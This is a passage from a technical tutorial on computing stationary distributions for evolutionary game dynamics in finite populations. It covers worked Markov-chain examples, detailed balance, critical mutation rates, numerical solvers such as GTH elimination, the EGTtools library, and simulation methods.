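$$\frac{T^+(0)}{T^-(1)}=\frac{0.1}{0.1375}=0.7273,\qquad \frac{T^+(1)}{T^-(2)}=\frac{0.13125}{0.2}=0.6563,$$

$$\frac{T^+(2)}{T^-(3)}=\frac{0.125}{0.1875}=0.6667,\qquad \frac{T^+(3)}{T^-(4)}=\frac{0.08125}{0.1}=0.8125.$$

The configuration without cooperators has a weight of 1, and each later weight is the previous one times the next ratio. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 2.78125, gives the probability of that configuration.

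| Cooperators k | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.7273 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.7273 × 0.6563 = 0.4773 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.4773 × 0.6667 = 0.3182 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.3182 × 0.8125 = 0.2585 | 0.093 |

The population consists entirely of defectors 36% of the time and entirely of cooperators 9% of the time. The average number of cooperators is

$$0.2615+2(0.1716)+3(0.1144)+4(0.0930)=1.320,$$

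which is a share of 0.330. Two shortcuts that later sections examine would give quite different shares: about 0.11 if mutation is assumed to be rare, and 0.23 if the population is treated as infinite.

We can check the result by comparing the flows between one and two cooperators, which should be equal. The upward flow is 0.26149 × 0.13125 = 0.03432, and the downward flow is 0.17160 × 0.2 = 0.03432. In a million steps, the population makes each of these transitions about 34,300 times. A second check, which also works for chains without detailed balance, is that the total flow into a configuration equals the total flow out. The configuration with two cooperators receives 0.03432 from the one with one cooperator and 0.11440 × 0.1875 = 0.02145 from the one with three, for a total of 0.05577. It loses 0.17160 × 0.325 = 0.05577.

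In a population this small, it matters whether individuals can pick themselves as role models. If they could not, imitation would be a third more frequent relative to mutation, and the average share of cooperators would drop from 0.330 to 0.301.

### What the ratios reveal

Configuration k + 1 is more common than configuration k exactly when the ratio T⁺(k)/T⁻(k + 1) exceeds one. In the example, all four ratios are below one, so the probabilities fall at every step from full defection to full cooperation.

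The stationary distribution for the ten-person Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section has a different shape. In Allen and Tarnita's version with a mutation rate of 0.1, the ratios stay below one up to eight cooperators and exceed one on the last two links. The probabilities therefore fall from 28% at full defection to 4% at eight cooperators, then rise to 7% at full cooperation. Selection favours defectors throughout, but the probabilities rise at the end because a population made up entirely of cooperators cannot change until a mutant appears.

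More complicated fitness functions can produce more peaks. Arnoldt and colleagues consider two types, each with a fitness that first rises with its own numbers, because its members help each other, and then falls, because they compete for the same resources. For one set of parameters and a population of 1,000, the distribution has peaks where type A makes up 0%, about 20% and 100% of the population. The population stays near one peak for a long time and then switches to another by chance.

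The stationary distribution is binomial if T⁺(i) is proportional to Z − i and T⁻(i) to i, with the same constant. The ratio on link k is then (Z − k)/(k + 1), and multiplying these ratios gives the binomial coefficients, as if each individual chose its strategy by tossing a coin. Claussen and Traulsen find this in a Moran process where each strategy earns 1 against the other and 0 against itself. In a population of 100, between 40 and 60 individuals then use the first strategy 96% of the time. The two uniform configurations are exceptions because mutation controls the rate of escape from them, but a population of 100 spends practically no time there unless mutation is astronomically rare.

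If the two constants differ, the coin is biased. Introspection dynamics has transition probabilities of this kind in games with a constant gain from switching, so its players are statistically independent in the long run.

Other games produce distributions with much heavier tails than a normal curve. Claussen and Traulsen fitted the tails for a population of 100 with the function exp(−bx^γ), where x is the distance from the peak and γ = 2 gives a normal curve. They found γ = 2.06 for the coin-tossing game, 0.87 when one type had a constant advantage, and 0.63 for a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the last two cases, large deviations from the most common configuration are far more frequent than under a normal curve fitted near the peak.

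A factor shared by all the probabilities of moving cancels in the ratios, but a factor that varies between configurations changes the distribution. In the model by Arnoldt and colleagues, time is continuous and individuals reproduce at a rate equal to their fitness, so events happen faster when average fitness is high. The population goes through the same sequences of configurations as in the Moran process, with the same probabilities, but spends less time in the fitter ones. In the ten-person Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 6 when everyone cooperates and 5 when everyone defects. If fitness equaled payoff, the ratio of time spent in full cooperation to time spent in full defection would fall by a sixth, from 0.26 to 0.21.

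### A closed form for constant payoff differences

In the donation game the payoff difference is the same in every configuration, and the product then simplifies. Let $q_C$ be the probability that a defector copies a cooperator when they compare payoffs, and $q_D$ the probability that a cooperator copies a defector. Define

$$\alpha_C=\frac{\mu Z}{(1-\mu)\,q_C},\qquad \alpha_D=\frac{\mu Z}{(1-\mu)\,q_D},$$

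which measure how strong mutation is relative to imitation. The transition probabilities become

$$T^+(i)=\frac{(1-\mu)q_C}{Z^2}(Z-i)(i+\alpha_C),\qquad T^-(i)=\frac{(1-\mu)q_D}{Z^2}\,i\,(Z-i+\alpha_D),$$

and multiplying the ratios gives

$$p_k\propto\binom{Z}{k}(\alpha_C)_k\,(\alpha_D)_{Z-k}\left(\frac{q_C}{q_D}\right)^k,$$

where $(a)_k=a(a+1)\cdots(a+k-1)$ and $(a)_0=1$. The example has $\alpha_C=4/3$, $\alpha_D=2/3$ and $q_C/q_D=1/2$. For k = 0 the expression is 880/81 and for k = 1 it is 640/81, and their ratio is the 0.7273 found above.

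Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Selection Mechanisms, Stationary Distributions, and Reversibility in Multiallelic Moran Models*, obtain a formula of the same form for two genetic types with constant fitness, although they account for mutation slightly differently. They compare models in which fitness affects which parent the offspring copies, which individual becomes a mate, or which individual dies. All three models favour the fitter type and have an exact solution for two types, but their distributions differ. With 100 individuals, fairly frequent mutation and a fitness advantage of 10%, selection at death shifts the distribution furthest towards the fitter type and selection through mate choice shifts it least.

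### The neutral case and the critical mutation rate

At β = 0 the distribution depends only on mutation and chance. Both copying probabilities are then one half under the pairwise comparison rule, so the two values of α are equal. The Moran process with mutation at birth has transition probabilities of the same form, with a different α:

$$\alpha_{\text{pairwise}}=\frac{2\mu Z}{1-\mu},\qquad \alpha_{\text{Moran}}=\frac{\mu Z}{1-2\mu}.$$

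For both processes, the ratio on link k is

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{p_k}=\frac{(Z-k)(k+\alpha)}{(k+1)(Z-k-1+\alpha)},$$

and the numerator minus the denominator is

$$(\alpha-1)(Z-2k-1).$$

The second factor is positive in the lower half of the range and negative in the upper half. If α is above one, the probabilities therefore rise towards the middle and fall again afterwards. If α is below one, they fall towards the middle and rise towards the ends. If α equals one, every ratio is one and the distribution is perfectly flat. Solving α = 1 for the mutation rate gives the critical rates:

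$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{2Z+1}\ \text{(pairwise comparison)},\qquad \mu_c=\frac{1}{Z+2}\ \text{(Moran)}.$$

For the population of four under pairwise comparison, the critical rate is 1/9. Without payoff differences, its stationary distribution would be:

| Mutation rate | 0 cooperators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.436 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.436 |
| 0.1 | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.212 |
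| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.113 | 0.240 | 0.294 | 0.240 | 0.113 |

At a mutation rate of 0.1, the neutral distribution is almost flat, so nearly all of the tilt towards defection in the worked example comes from selection.

At the critical rate, a Moran process has about one mutation in Z steps, during which there are as many births as individuals. Under neutral pairwise comparison, half of all comparisons end without copying, so roughly half as many mutations offset imitation. For 100 individuals, the critical rate is 0.0098 for the Moran process and 0.0050 for pairwise comparison. If individuals cannot pick themselves as role models, the pairwise rate becomes 1/(2Z − 1). If a mutant can also draw its current strategy, the Moran rate doubles to 2/(Z + 2), or 1/6 for ten individuals. Allen and Tarnita use mutation rates on either side of that value. At 0.1 their population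 is most often uniform, and at 0.2 the most common configuration is mixed.

Detailed balance shows that the distribution is uniform at every population size Z when the mutation rate is 1/(Z + 2). Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, found this rate with an approximation for large populations. They concluded that the distribution is strictly uniform only as Z goes to infinity, partly because their simulations showed slightly lower probabilities near the ends. Rounding the mutation rate may explain those lower probabilities. In a population of 100, a rate of 0.01 instead of 1/102 makes the ends about 7% less likely than the middle.

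They also generalise the result to d strategies, for which the critical probability of mutating to each other strategy is 1/(Z + d). In simulations with three strategies and 60 individuals, the stationary distribution peaked where all strategies were equally common at a rate of 0.05, while a rate of 0.005 kept the population mostly uniform.

As mutation becomes very rare, the neutral probabilities of the mixed configurations become proportional to 1/[k(Z − k)]. In a population of 100, a single mutant among 99 others is about 25 times as common as an even split, because most mutant lines die out while they are still small.

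With selection, each end of the distribution has its own critical rate. Comparing T⁺(Z − 1) with T⁻(Z) for the pairwise rule shows that full cooperation is more common than the configuration next to it only if

$$\mu<\frac{q_C}{Z+q_C}.$$

For full defection, $q_D$ replaces $q_C$. In the worked example, the limits are 1/13 ≈ 0.077 for full cooperation and 1/7 ≈ 0.143 for full defection. The mutation rate of 0.1 lies between them, so the distribution has a peak at full defection and none at full cooperation. If payoff differences vary between configurations, the limit at each end uses the value of $q_C$ or $q_D$ at the link next to that end.

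### Larger populations

The product formula needs one ratio per link, so the computing time grows in proportion to Z if the program stores the running product. Recomputing the product from the start for every k makes the time grow with Z². The transition matrix for two strategies and 1,000 individuals has about a million entries, but only 3,001 of them can be nonzero. Hindersin and colleagues found that a solver designed for such matrices also takes time proportional to Z and is only slightly slower than the formula.

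Very large or small products can cause trouble under strong selection. Hindersin and colleagues give an example with 20 individuals and β = 100 in which the ratio of downward to upward moves, without mutation, is about 10⁸⁴. Four such factors multiplied together exceed the largest number that standard double precision can hold, about 10³⁰⁸. Mutation keeps single ratios less extreme, but a product over hundreds of links can still become too large. The remedy is to add logarithms:

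$$\ln p_k=\ln p_0+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left[\ln T^+(j)-\ln T^-(j+1)\right].$$

The program temporarily sets $\ln p_0$ to zero, computes all the sums and subtracts the largest from each. It then takes exponentials, which makes the largest weight exactly one, and divides each weight by their total. Any weight that the computer rounds to zero belongs to a configuration too rare to matter.

The formula doesn't apply to the Wright-Fisher process, because the population can skip configurations in a single step, so more than one path crosses each cut between neighboring configurations. The eigenvector equation still holds, but its matrix is full, so the time to solve it typically grows as Z³. The Python package that accompanies *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2013) makes the same distinction, computing exact stationary distributions for processes with detailed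 balance and approximate ones for the rest.

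## Solving the chain for three or more strategies

With two strategies, the configurations form a line. Each link is the only connection between the two parts of the line it joins, so the stationary flows across it in opposite directions must be equal. With three, the configurations form a triangular grid with many loops, and these flows can differ. The product formula then usually gives wrong probabilities, so a program has to solve the balance conditions for all configurations together.

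### Probability that flows in circles

Two people playing rock-paper-scissors are enough to show the difference. The winner earns 1, the loser −1, and a tie pays 0. With β = (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55, under pairwise comparison a loser copies the winner with probability 3/4 and a winner copies the loser with probability 1/4. The mutation rate is 0.1, and a mutant is equally likely to take either of the other two strategies. There are six configurations: RR, PP and SS, where both use the same strategy, and RP, PS and SR, where they differ.

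Only mutation can change RR, so it leads to RP and to SR with probability 0.05 each. From RP, the probabilities of reaching the two neighbouring uniform configurations are

$$T_{RP\to PP}=\tfrac12\cdot 0.9\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot 0.05=0.3625,\qquad T_{RP\to RR}=\tfrac12\cdot 0.9\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot 0.05=0.1375.$$

Either player can also mutate to scissors, which leads to PS or SR with probability 0.025 each. The other configurations follow the same pattern.

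By symmetry, the three uniform configurations each have probability u, and the three mixed ones each have probability m. In each step, RR loses probability 0.1u and gains 0.1375m from RP and 0.3625m from SR. The loss and gain balance in the stationary distribution, so u = 5m. Since the six probabilities sum to 1, u = 5/18 and m = 1/18.

Now compare the flows. From RR to RP the flow is 0.01389 per step, and in the other direction it is 0.00764, which leaves a surplus of 0.00625. From RP to PP it is 0.02014 against 0.01389, the same surplus. This surplus runs through all six links of the loop

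$$RR\to RP\to PP\to PS\to SS\to SR\to RR.$$

As much probability enters each configuration as leaves it, so the distribution stays constant, but the population completes one net circuit every 160 steps on average. The only condition that always holds is global balance,

$$p_i\sum_{j\neq i}T_{i\to j}=\sum_{j\neq i}p_j\,T_{j\to i},$$

which compares the total flows of a configuration and says nothing about single links. Traulsen and colleagues describe the general case as a probability current without sources, of which a current that vanishes everywhere is a special case.

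Detailed balance can be tested without knowing the stationary distribution. If it holds, the product of the transition probabilities around any loop is the same in both directions, because the stationary probabilities cancel. In the example, the product in one direction is (0.3625/0.1375)³ ≈ 18 times the product in the other, so the answer from the product formula depends on the route. Going from RR to PP through RP makes PP 2.6 times as likely as RR, and going through SR and PS makes it 0.38 times as likely, but the correct ratio is 1.

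Detailed balance can fail even when payoffs aren't cyclic. Suppose the three strategies always earn 0, 1 and 2, whatever the opponent does, and β = ln 3. Without mutation, imitation would favour neither direction round the loop. Mutation adds the same amount to likely and unlikely moves, which changes their ratios and makes the two products differ by 13%. The product formula may still be a fair approximation when the discrepancy is this small. *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* reports computations in which detailed balance nearly holds and the formula works well.

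If payoffs have no effect and all mutations are equally likely, detailed balance holds exactly for any number of strategies. For the pairwise comparison rule with role models from the other Z − 1 individuals, the distribution is

$$p_{\mathbf i}\propto\prod_{U=1}^{d}\frac{(\alpha)_{i_U}}{i_U!},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2\mu(Z-1)}{(1-\mu)(d-1)},$$

with $(\alpha)_k$ as in the previous section. With three strategies, all configurations are equally likely at a mutation rate of exactly 1/Z.

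Andrae, Cremer and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy production of cyclic population dynamics*, measure how far a cyclic game is from detailed balance. For each link they multiply the surplus flow by the logarithm of the ratio of the two flows. The sum over all links, called entropy production, is zero only under detailed balance. In their continuous-time model, each strategy replaces the one it beats at rate k and mutates to each of the others at rate m. In simulations with 2 to 400 individuals, entropy production peaked near m = k/(2Z), where the distribution is almost flat. At lower mutation rates the population moves round the edges of the triangle from one uniform configuration to the next, but each move needs a new mutant, so the circulation slows in proportion to m. At high rates mutation outweighs the cyclic replacement, and mutation alone obeys detailed balance.

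### How many configurations, and how much memory

The number of configurations, $\binom{Z+d-1}{d-1}$, grows roughly as $Z^{d-1}$. Each configuration has at most d(d − 1) neighbours, so nearly all entries of the transition matrix are zero. A sparse format stores only the nonzero entries and their positions. The table assumes a population of 100, eight bytes per number and four bytes per position.

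| Strategies | Configurations | Nonzero entries | Full matrix | Sparse matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 301 | 82 kB | 4 kB |
| 3 | 5,151 | 35,451 | 212 MB | 0.4 MB |
| 4 | 176,851 | 2,237,251 | 250 GB | 28 MB |
| 5 | 4,598,126 | 93,023,626 | 169 TB | 1.1 GB |

A laptop can't hold the full matrix for four strategies, but it can hold the sparse matrix for five. Six strategies give 97 million configurations, and even the sparse matrix then takes about 35 GB.

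### Three standard methods

The simplest method is a dense eigenvector routine. The program builds the full matrix, computes all its eigenvectors, picks the one whose eigenvalue is closest to 1 and divides it by its sum. This method suits three strategies and a population of about 100. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of configurations, so adding a fourth strategy would multiply it by about 40,000, and the matrix might not fit in memory.

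A sparse linear solver takes advantage of the zeros in the transition matrix. The program sets one configuration's probability to 1 and normalises at the end, as Hindersin and colleagues do for two strategies. This configuration should be a common one, such as a uniform configuration when mutation is rare. If its true probability were 10⁻³²⁰, setting it to 1 would make the others too large for standard double precision.

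Memory is the main limit here too, because solving the equations fills in many of the zeros. When a solver eliminates a configuration, it has to connect all of that configuration's neighbours with one another, so the order of elimination matters. One good order sorts the configurations by the number of individuals using strategy A. A single step changes this number by at most one, so each group of configurations with the same number connects only to the groups just above and below it, and the program can eliminate one group at a time. For a population of 100, the largest group has 101 configurations with three strategies, 5,151 with four and 176,851 with five. Storing a full block for every group takes about 3 MB, 4.4 GB and 3.8 TB respectively. General-purpose solvers choose their own order and often need less, but five strategies remain very demanding.

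Repeated multiplication, which applies the master equation until the result settles, needs almost no memory beyond the sparse matrix. One step costs one multiplication per nonzero entry. The number of steps again depends on the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, λ₂. Without payoff differences, and with mutants that always switch,

$$\lambda_2=1-\frac{\mu d}{(d-1)Z}.$$

For 100 individuals, three strategies and μ = 0.01, this is 0.99985, and reducing the error a millionfold takes about 92,000 steps, or three billion multiplications, which a computer can do in a few seconds. Five strategies take about 10¹³ multiplications, or about three hours at a billion per second. Repeated multiplication can thus handle five strategies, which the other two methods cannot, as long as λ₂ is not much closer to 1 than 0.99985.

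Twenty repeated squarings of the transition matrix cover about a million steps, and the resulting powers have the same stationary distribution. But each squaring creates more nonzero entries, so the method soon needs the full matrix. Krylov methods, such as the Arnoldi routine in standard numerical libraries, keep the matrix sparse and combine the results of several multiplications, which usually reduces the number of steps.

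### When the second eigenvalue is close to one

If λ₂ is very close to 1, part of the difference between the starting distribution and the stationary one takes extremely long to disappear. Rare mutation can cause this. In the neutral formula above, 1 − λ₂ is proportional to μ, so lowering the mutation rate from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the number of steps required by ten thousand.

Selection can have a much larger effect when it favours several separate mixes of strategies. In *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) compare two games with two strategies each. In the coexistence game, a player earns 2 against the other strategy and 1 against its own. In the coordination game, these payoffs are swapped. They compute the mixing time, which is the time until the distribution comes within a distance of 1/4 of the stationary one. The distance is half the sum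 of the absolute differences in probability.

Stronger selection shortens the mixing time in the coexistence game, because it pulls the population towards a single mix from any starting point. It lengthens the mixing time in the coordination game, where the population first settles near one of the two uniform configurations and then switches to the other at a rate that is exponentially small in Z. Without mutation, stronger selection has the opposite effect on the time the population takes to become uniform, so a short fixation time does not imply that the stationary distribution will be easy to compute. Slow switching can also occur outside coordination games. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (DeVille and Galiardi, 2015) studies a game of the Prisoner's Dilemma type in which mutation can create several attractors, and a large population jumps between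 them only on long timescales.

Repeated multiplication can then appear to have converged before it has. Suppose λ₂ = 1 − 10⁻⁸ and the program stops once a step changes the probabilities by less than 10⁻⁹ in total. The remaining error is roughly the last change divided by 1 − λ₂, so it can be 0.1. The distribution within each cluster of configurations will look correct, but the division of probability between the clusters will still reflect the starting point. In a perfectly symmetric coordination game, a symmetric start avoids this problem because it gives each side its correct half from the beginning, but it doesn't help in games where one side should have more than the other.

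*Stationary Stability* also reports slow convergence for rock-paper-scissors and attributes it to the distance from detailed balance. But slow convergence does not require circulation. The coordination game converges extremely slowly even though it has only two strategies and therefore satisfies detailed balance.

The other two methods don't require waiting for convergence, but they are vulnerable to rounding error. Double precision keeps about sixteen digits, and the error in a computed eigenvector is very roughly 10⁻¹⁶ divided by the gap 1 − λ₂. With a gap of 10⁻⁸, this error is harmless. With a gap of 10⁻¹⁶, rounding makes the first two eigenvalues indistinguishable, and the routine may return any mixture of their eigenvectors. A linear solver has the same problem because its equations become almost redundant. Repeating the calculation with more digits can reveal these errors. Hindersin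 and colleagues did this for their two-strategy algorithms and found that errors fell quickly as precision rose, at least for the parameters they examined.

### Elimination without subtraction

Much of the rounding error arises because solvers normally compute the probability of leaving a configuration as one minus the probability of staying. If a uniform population changes with probability 10⁻¹², the computer rounds the probability of staying to a number just below 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a result that can be off by about 0.006%. If the probability of leaving is 10⁻¹⁷, the probability of staying rounds to exactly 1, and the result is zero.

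In 1985, Grassmann, Taksar and Heyman published an elimination method that avoids this. *Accurate calculations of Stationary Distributions and Mean First Passage Times* (Hunter, 2015) describes it in three steps. The configurations are numbered from 1 to M, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from i to j.

1. For n = M, M − 1, …, 2, add up the probabilities of moving from n to the configurations that remain, $S_n=\sum_{j<n}p_{nj}$. Then remove n and update all the others: $$p_{ij}\leftarrow p_{ij}+\frac{p_{in}\,p_{nj}}{S_n}\qquad (i,j<n).$$
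2. Set $r_1=1$ and compute, for n = 2, 3, …, M, $$r_n=\frac{1}{S_n}\sum_{i<n}r_i\,p_{in},$$ using the values of $p_{in}$ from just before the removal of n.
3. Divide every $r_n$ by the sum of them all.

The update in the first step treats a move from i to n, a stay there of any length and a move on to j as one direct move from i to j. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the population leaves RP with probability 0.3625 + 0.1375 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.55. Removing RP therefore creates a direct link from RR to PP with probability 0.05 × 0.3625/0.55 = 0.033. The remaining configurations keep their relative probabilities, so the second step can put the removed ones back one at a time.

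The program only adds, multiplies and divides positive numbers, so small probabilities keep their relative accuracy. It needs accurate probabilities of moving, which it should take directly from the update rule, and never uses the probability of staying.

Bu and Zhao (2026), in *GTH Algorithm, Censored Markov Chains, and RG-Factorization in Block-Form*, point out that the method is mathematically a rearrangement of ordinary Gaussian elimination, which can become unstable with many states. They recommend removing the least likely states first. If mutation is rare, this means removing the mixed configurations first and the uniform ones last.

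The method's weakness is its running time, which grows as the cube of the number of configurations if the program ignores the zeros, as with the dense eigenvector routine. Bu and Zhao describe a version that removes whole blocks of states, which fits the grouping by number of A-players. For 100 individuals and three strategies, the cubes of the block sizes add up to about 27 million, whereas the cube of 5,151 is 137 billion. For four strategies, the sum is about 2 × 10¹², which is still practical. Within each block, the program has to invert a matrix, and it cannot simply replace the subtraction with a sum there. Bu and Zhao suggest applying the original method inside each block.

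Hunter extends the procedure to compute the average time the population takes to get from any configuration to any other. In a game with several stable mixes, these times show directly how long the population stays near one of them.

### What EGTtools computes

*EGTtools* (Fernández Domingos, Santos and Lenaerts, 2023) is an open-source library, written in Python and C++, that does most of these calculations. The user defines a game and chooses the population size, selection intensity and mutation rate. The PairwiseComparison class returns the transition matrix, and a separate function returns the stationary distribution. The library also offers the replicator equation, the rare-mutation chain and simulation.

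In the Hawk-Dove game, hawks fight over a resource and doves retreat. One of the paper's examples adds a third strategy, humans, who feed the doves and avoid the hawks. With 100 individuals, β = 1 and μ = 0.01, the library solves the chain of 5,151 configurations, and most of the probability lies around the stable equilibrium of the deterministic equation. The example code first transposes the matrix, whose rows sum to one, because the function requires columns that sum to one. For another game with six strategies and 100 individuals, Fernández Domingos and colleagues use simulation to estimate only the share of each strategy, not the full distribution.

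The source code of EGTtools also contains an older Python class, StochDynamics. It builds a sparse transition matrix but converts it to a dense one to compute the eigenvectors, so it has the memory limits of the dense method. It selects the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is closest to 1, takes the absolute values of its entries and normalises them. Taking absolute values hides any mix of positive and negative entries, which would show that the eigenvector is not a stationary distribution.

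The class warns the user if any entry of the matrix is close to 1. The stated tolerance is 10⁻¹¹, but the comparison function adds a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ by default, so the warning appears once the mutation rate is below about 10⁻⁵. The warning doesn't appear in a coordination game with strong selection and μ = 0.01, where no entry is near 1 but the second eigenvalue can be. If the user leaves the mutation rate at its default of zero, the class switches to the rare-mutation chain and returns one number per strategy instead of one per configuration.

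With four or more strategies, StochDynamics has a more serious fault. For four strategies, it finds the neighbours of a configuration by going through all orderings of the list 1, −1, 0, 0. Python treats the two zeros as different items, so each neighbour comes up twice, and the code subtracts each transition probability twice when it calculates the probability of staying. As a result, the columns for mixed configurations do not sum to one, and the resulting vector is not the stationary distribution. With three strategies, the list has only one zero, so this does not happen. The documentation recommends PairwiseComparison in any case, because it is faster and supports more precise number types.

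### When individuals differ or live on a network

If individuals have different payoffs or different neighbours, a state must list everyone's strategy, and there are up to $d^Z$ states. In the model of Foster and colleagues, each state has only Z(d − 1) neighbouring states, those in which exactly one player's strategy differs, so the matrix is still sparse. With two strategies and 20 individuals, there are about a million states and 22 million nonzero entries, which a laptop can store. With three strategies, 13 individuals already produce 1.6 million states. With two strategies and 100 individuals, there are about 10³⁰ states, too many to store even in a sparse format.

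Hindersin and colleagues note that on some networks, symmetry lets a program reduce the number of states by merging equivalent ones. On a star, where one central individual is connected to all the others, only the strategy of the centre and the number of outer individuals using each strategy matter. With two strategies, this leaves 2Z states instead of $2^Z$. Similarly, a population of 50 rich and 50 poor individuals who all interact with one another has 51 × 51 = 2,601 configurations. The version of EGTtools described in the 2023 paper does not cover networks.

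For one class of models the size of the population hardly matters. When players update by introspection in an additive game, where the gain from switching does not depend on what the others do, their strategies are independent in the long run. The stationary distribution is then a product with one factor per player. Couto and Pal established this in 2023 for the case without mutation, and Foster and colleagues extended it to mutation in 2026. Each player i may have its own selection intensity, gain from defecting and mutation probabilities. The formula given earlier for introspection then yields that player's probability of cooperating, $p_i$. Writing $a_i=1$ if player i cooperates and 0 otherwise, the result is

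$$\pi_{\mathbf a}=\prod_{i=1}^{Z}p_i^{\,a_i}(1-p_i)^{1-a_i}.$$

The proof relies on the Fermi function, under which the probabilities of switching to cooperation and away from it add up to one. Whenever player i gets a turn, it therefore ends up cooperating with probability $p_i$, whether or not it cooperated before. This probability doesn't depend on the other players' strategies because the game is additive. Once everyone has had a turn, all strategies are independent and the distribution is exactly stationary. For 100 players this takes about 519 steps on average, no matter how strong selection is or how rare mutation is. The second eigenvalue is 1 − 1/Z.

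Foster and colleagues check the formula for three players in a public goods game with different contributions and multipliers. The players cooperate with probabilities 0.267, 0.5 and 0.9. For all eight states, the product matches the solution of the full linear system to four decimal places. The most likely states, at 0.33 each, are the two in which the first player defects and the third cooperates.

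The same reasoning applies to three or more strategies. If the payoff differences between a player's own strategies never depend on what the other players do, each player follows a separate chain with d states, one for each strategy. With 100 players and five strategies, a program can then solve 100 systems of five equations instead of one system of $5^{100}$ equations.

But few games are additive. The donation game and the linear public goods game are, but a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not, because defecting instead of cooperating adds 2 to a player's payoff against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. In the Stag Hunt, defecting raises a player's payoff against a defector but lowers it against a cooperator. When a game is not additive, the players' strategies are correlated, and in general only the full system of $d^Z$ equations gives the exact distribution.

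## Estimating by simulation and checking the answer

Some populations, such as 100 individuals on an irregular network, have too many states for any solver, but a program can simulate such a population and count how many individuals use each strategy at each step. The long-run share of time spent in each state equals its stationary probability, so averaging these counts over time estimates each strategy's average count under the stationary distribution. Simulation also suits models whose payoffs make exact analysis impractical, which is often the case when players judge strategies by a few random encounters. *An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018) presents a free program that can simulate such players.

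### Running the simulation

In each step, the program updates one individual, using random numbers to decide every chance event in the update rule, such as mutation and copying. It then adds one to the count for the current configuration, even if the configuration hasn't changed. At the end, each configuration's count divided by the total count estimates its probability.

The early part of a run depends on its starting point, so the program discards that part and averages the rest over several independent runs. The example in egttools' *Numerical simulations* is a Hawk-Dove game with 100 individuals, β = 1 and μ = 0.001. It uses ten runs of a million generations each and discards the first thousand generations of every run.

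The second eigenvalue, λ₂, determines how fast the influence of the starting point fades, and therefore how long the runs should be. Successive configurations are also nearly identical, so T steps provide only about as much information as T(1 − λ₂)/2 independent observations. Without payoff differences, λ₂ would be 0.99998 in the tutorial's population. If a generation is a single update, a run of a million generations is equivalent to about ten independent observations, and discarding the first thousand removes only 2% of the starting point's influence.

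Selection towards a stable mixture makes the effect of the starting population fade much faster. The tutorial compares simulated and exact averages for β from 0.0001 to 10, with 30 runs per value, and the errors are largest at low β. At β = 0, the standard error of a strategy's average share would still be about 0.024 after 30 runs. A program should estimate this error from the differences between runs, because treating the steps within a run as independent greatly underestimates it.

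With many strategies, most configurations never occur in a run, so it makes sense to store only those that do. egttools' *Apply numerical methods* describes a function that does this. It also describes one that records only the share of each strategy, for use when there are too many configurations to number with a 64-bit integer. With 100 individuals, 18 strategies are enough to exceed that limit.

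### Skipping the steps in which nothing changes

Many steps leave the population as it was. Let q be the probability that a step changes the present configuration, which is T⁺ + T⁻ for two strategies. The number of steps K that the population spends there, including the one in which it leaves, has a geometric distribution:

$$P(K=k)=(1-q)^{k-1}q,\qquad \text{with mean } \frac1q.$$

The program can therefore draw K directly. If U is a random number between 0 and 1,

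$$K=\left\lceil \frac{\ln U}{\ln(1-q)}\right\rceil$$

has the right distribution, where the brackets mean rounding up. The program adds K to the count of the current configuration and then chooses among the possible moves in proportion to their transition probabilities. With two strategies, the number of A-players rises with probability T⁺/(T⁺ + T⁻).

In a uniform population with μ = 10⁻⁶, one draw replaces a million steps on average. When q is very small, the program should compute ln(1 − q) with the function that most languages call log1p. Otherwise 1 − q may round to 1, and the formula divides by zero.

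Probability theorists call the sequence of distinct configurations the jump chain, and *Jump Markov Chains and Rejection-Free Metropolis Algorithms* (2019) pairs it with a list of the waiting times. A common mistake is to count each visit once and ignore how long it lasted. *Adaptive Importance Tempering* (2026) explains that the visits alone follow a different distribution, proportional to the stationary probability times q. For the population of four in the donation game, counting only visits would put full defection at 18% instead of 36% and full cooperation at 5% instead of 9%. The program may add the average waiting time 1/q instead of a random waiting time K. This reduces the noise in the estimate, but the result is no longer a possible history of the original chain.

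Hindersin and colleagues use geometric waiting times in their Moran simulations. When the number of A-players changes, it rises with probability $\omega_A/(\omega_A+\omega_B)$, where $\omega_A$ and $\omega_B$ are the fitnesses of A- and B-players. This formula is correct only without mutation. In the ten-person Prisoner's Dilemma with exponential fitness, five defectors and μ = 0.1, the next change adds a defector with probability 0.718, whereas the formula gives 0.772. In a uniform population, a simulation using the formula could even remove an individual from a strategy that nobody uses.

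*Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* skipped steps in which the program picks two identical individuals. The later *Self-loops in evolutionary graph theory* uses a continuous-time version, the Gillespie algorithm, with exponential waiting times. It gives the mean waiting time as the total rate of change, but the mean must be one divided by that rate.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the Moran process, in which one birth happens at a time, "prohibitively inefficient" for this purpose and uses the Wright-Fisher process instead. When mutation is rare, much of that inefficiency comes from idle steps, so skipping them weakens the objection.

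### Comparing three methods

Hindersin and colleagues programmed the direct formula, a matrix solver and a simulation for the Moran process with two strategies. The formula and the solver compute the stationary distribution in time proportional to Z, whatever the game or selection intensity. A simulation's running time depends on both, and nobody can know in advance how long the simulation must run. Hindersin and colleagues therefore advise setting a maximum number of steps.

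Their stopping rule compares successive estimates by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same configurations, this is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

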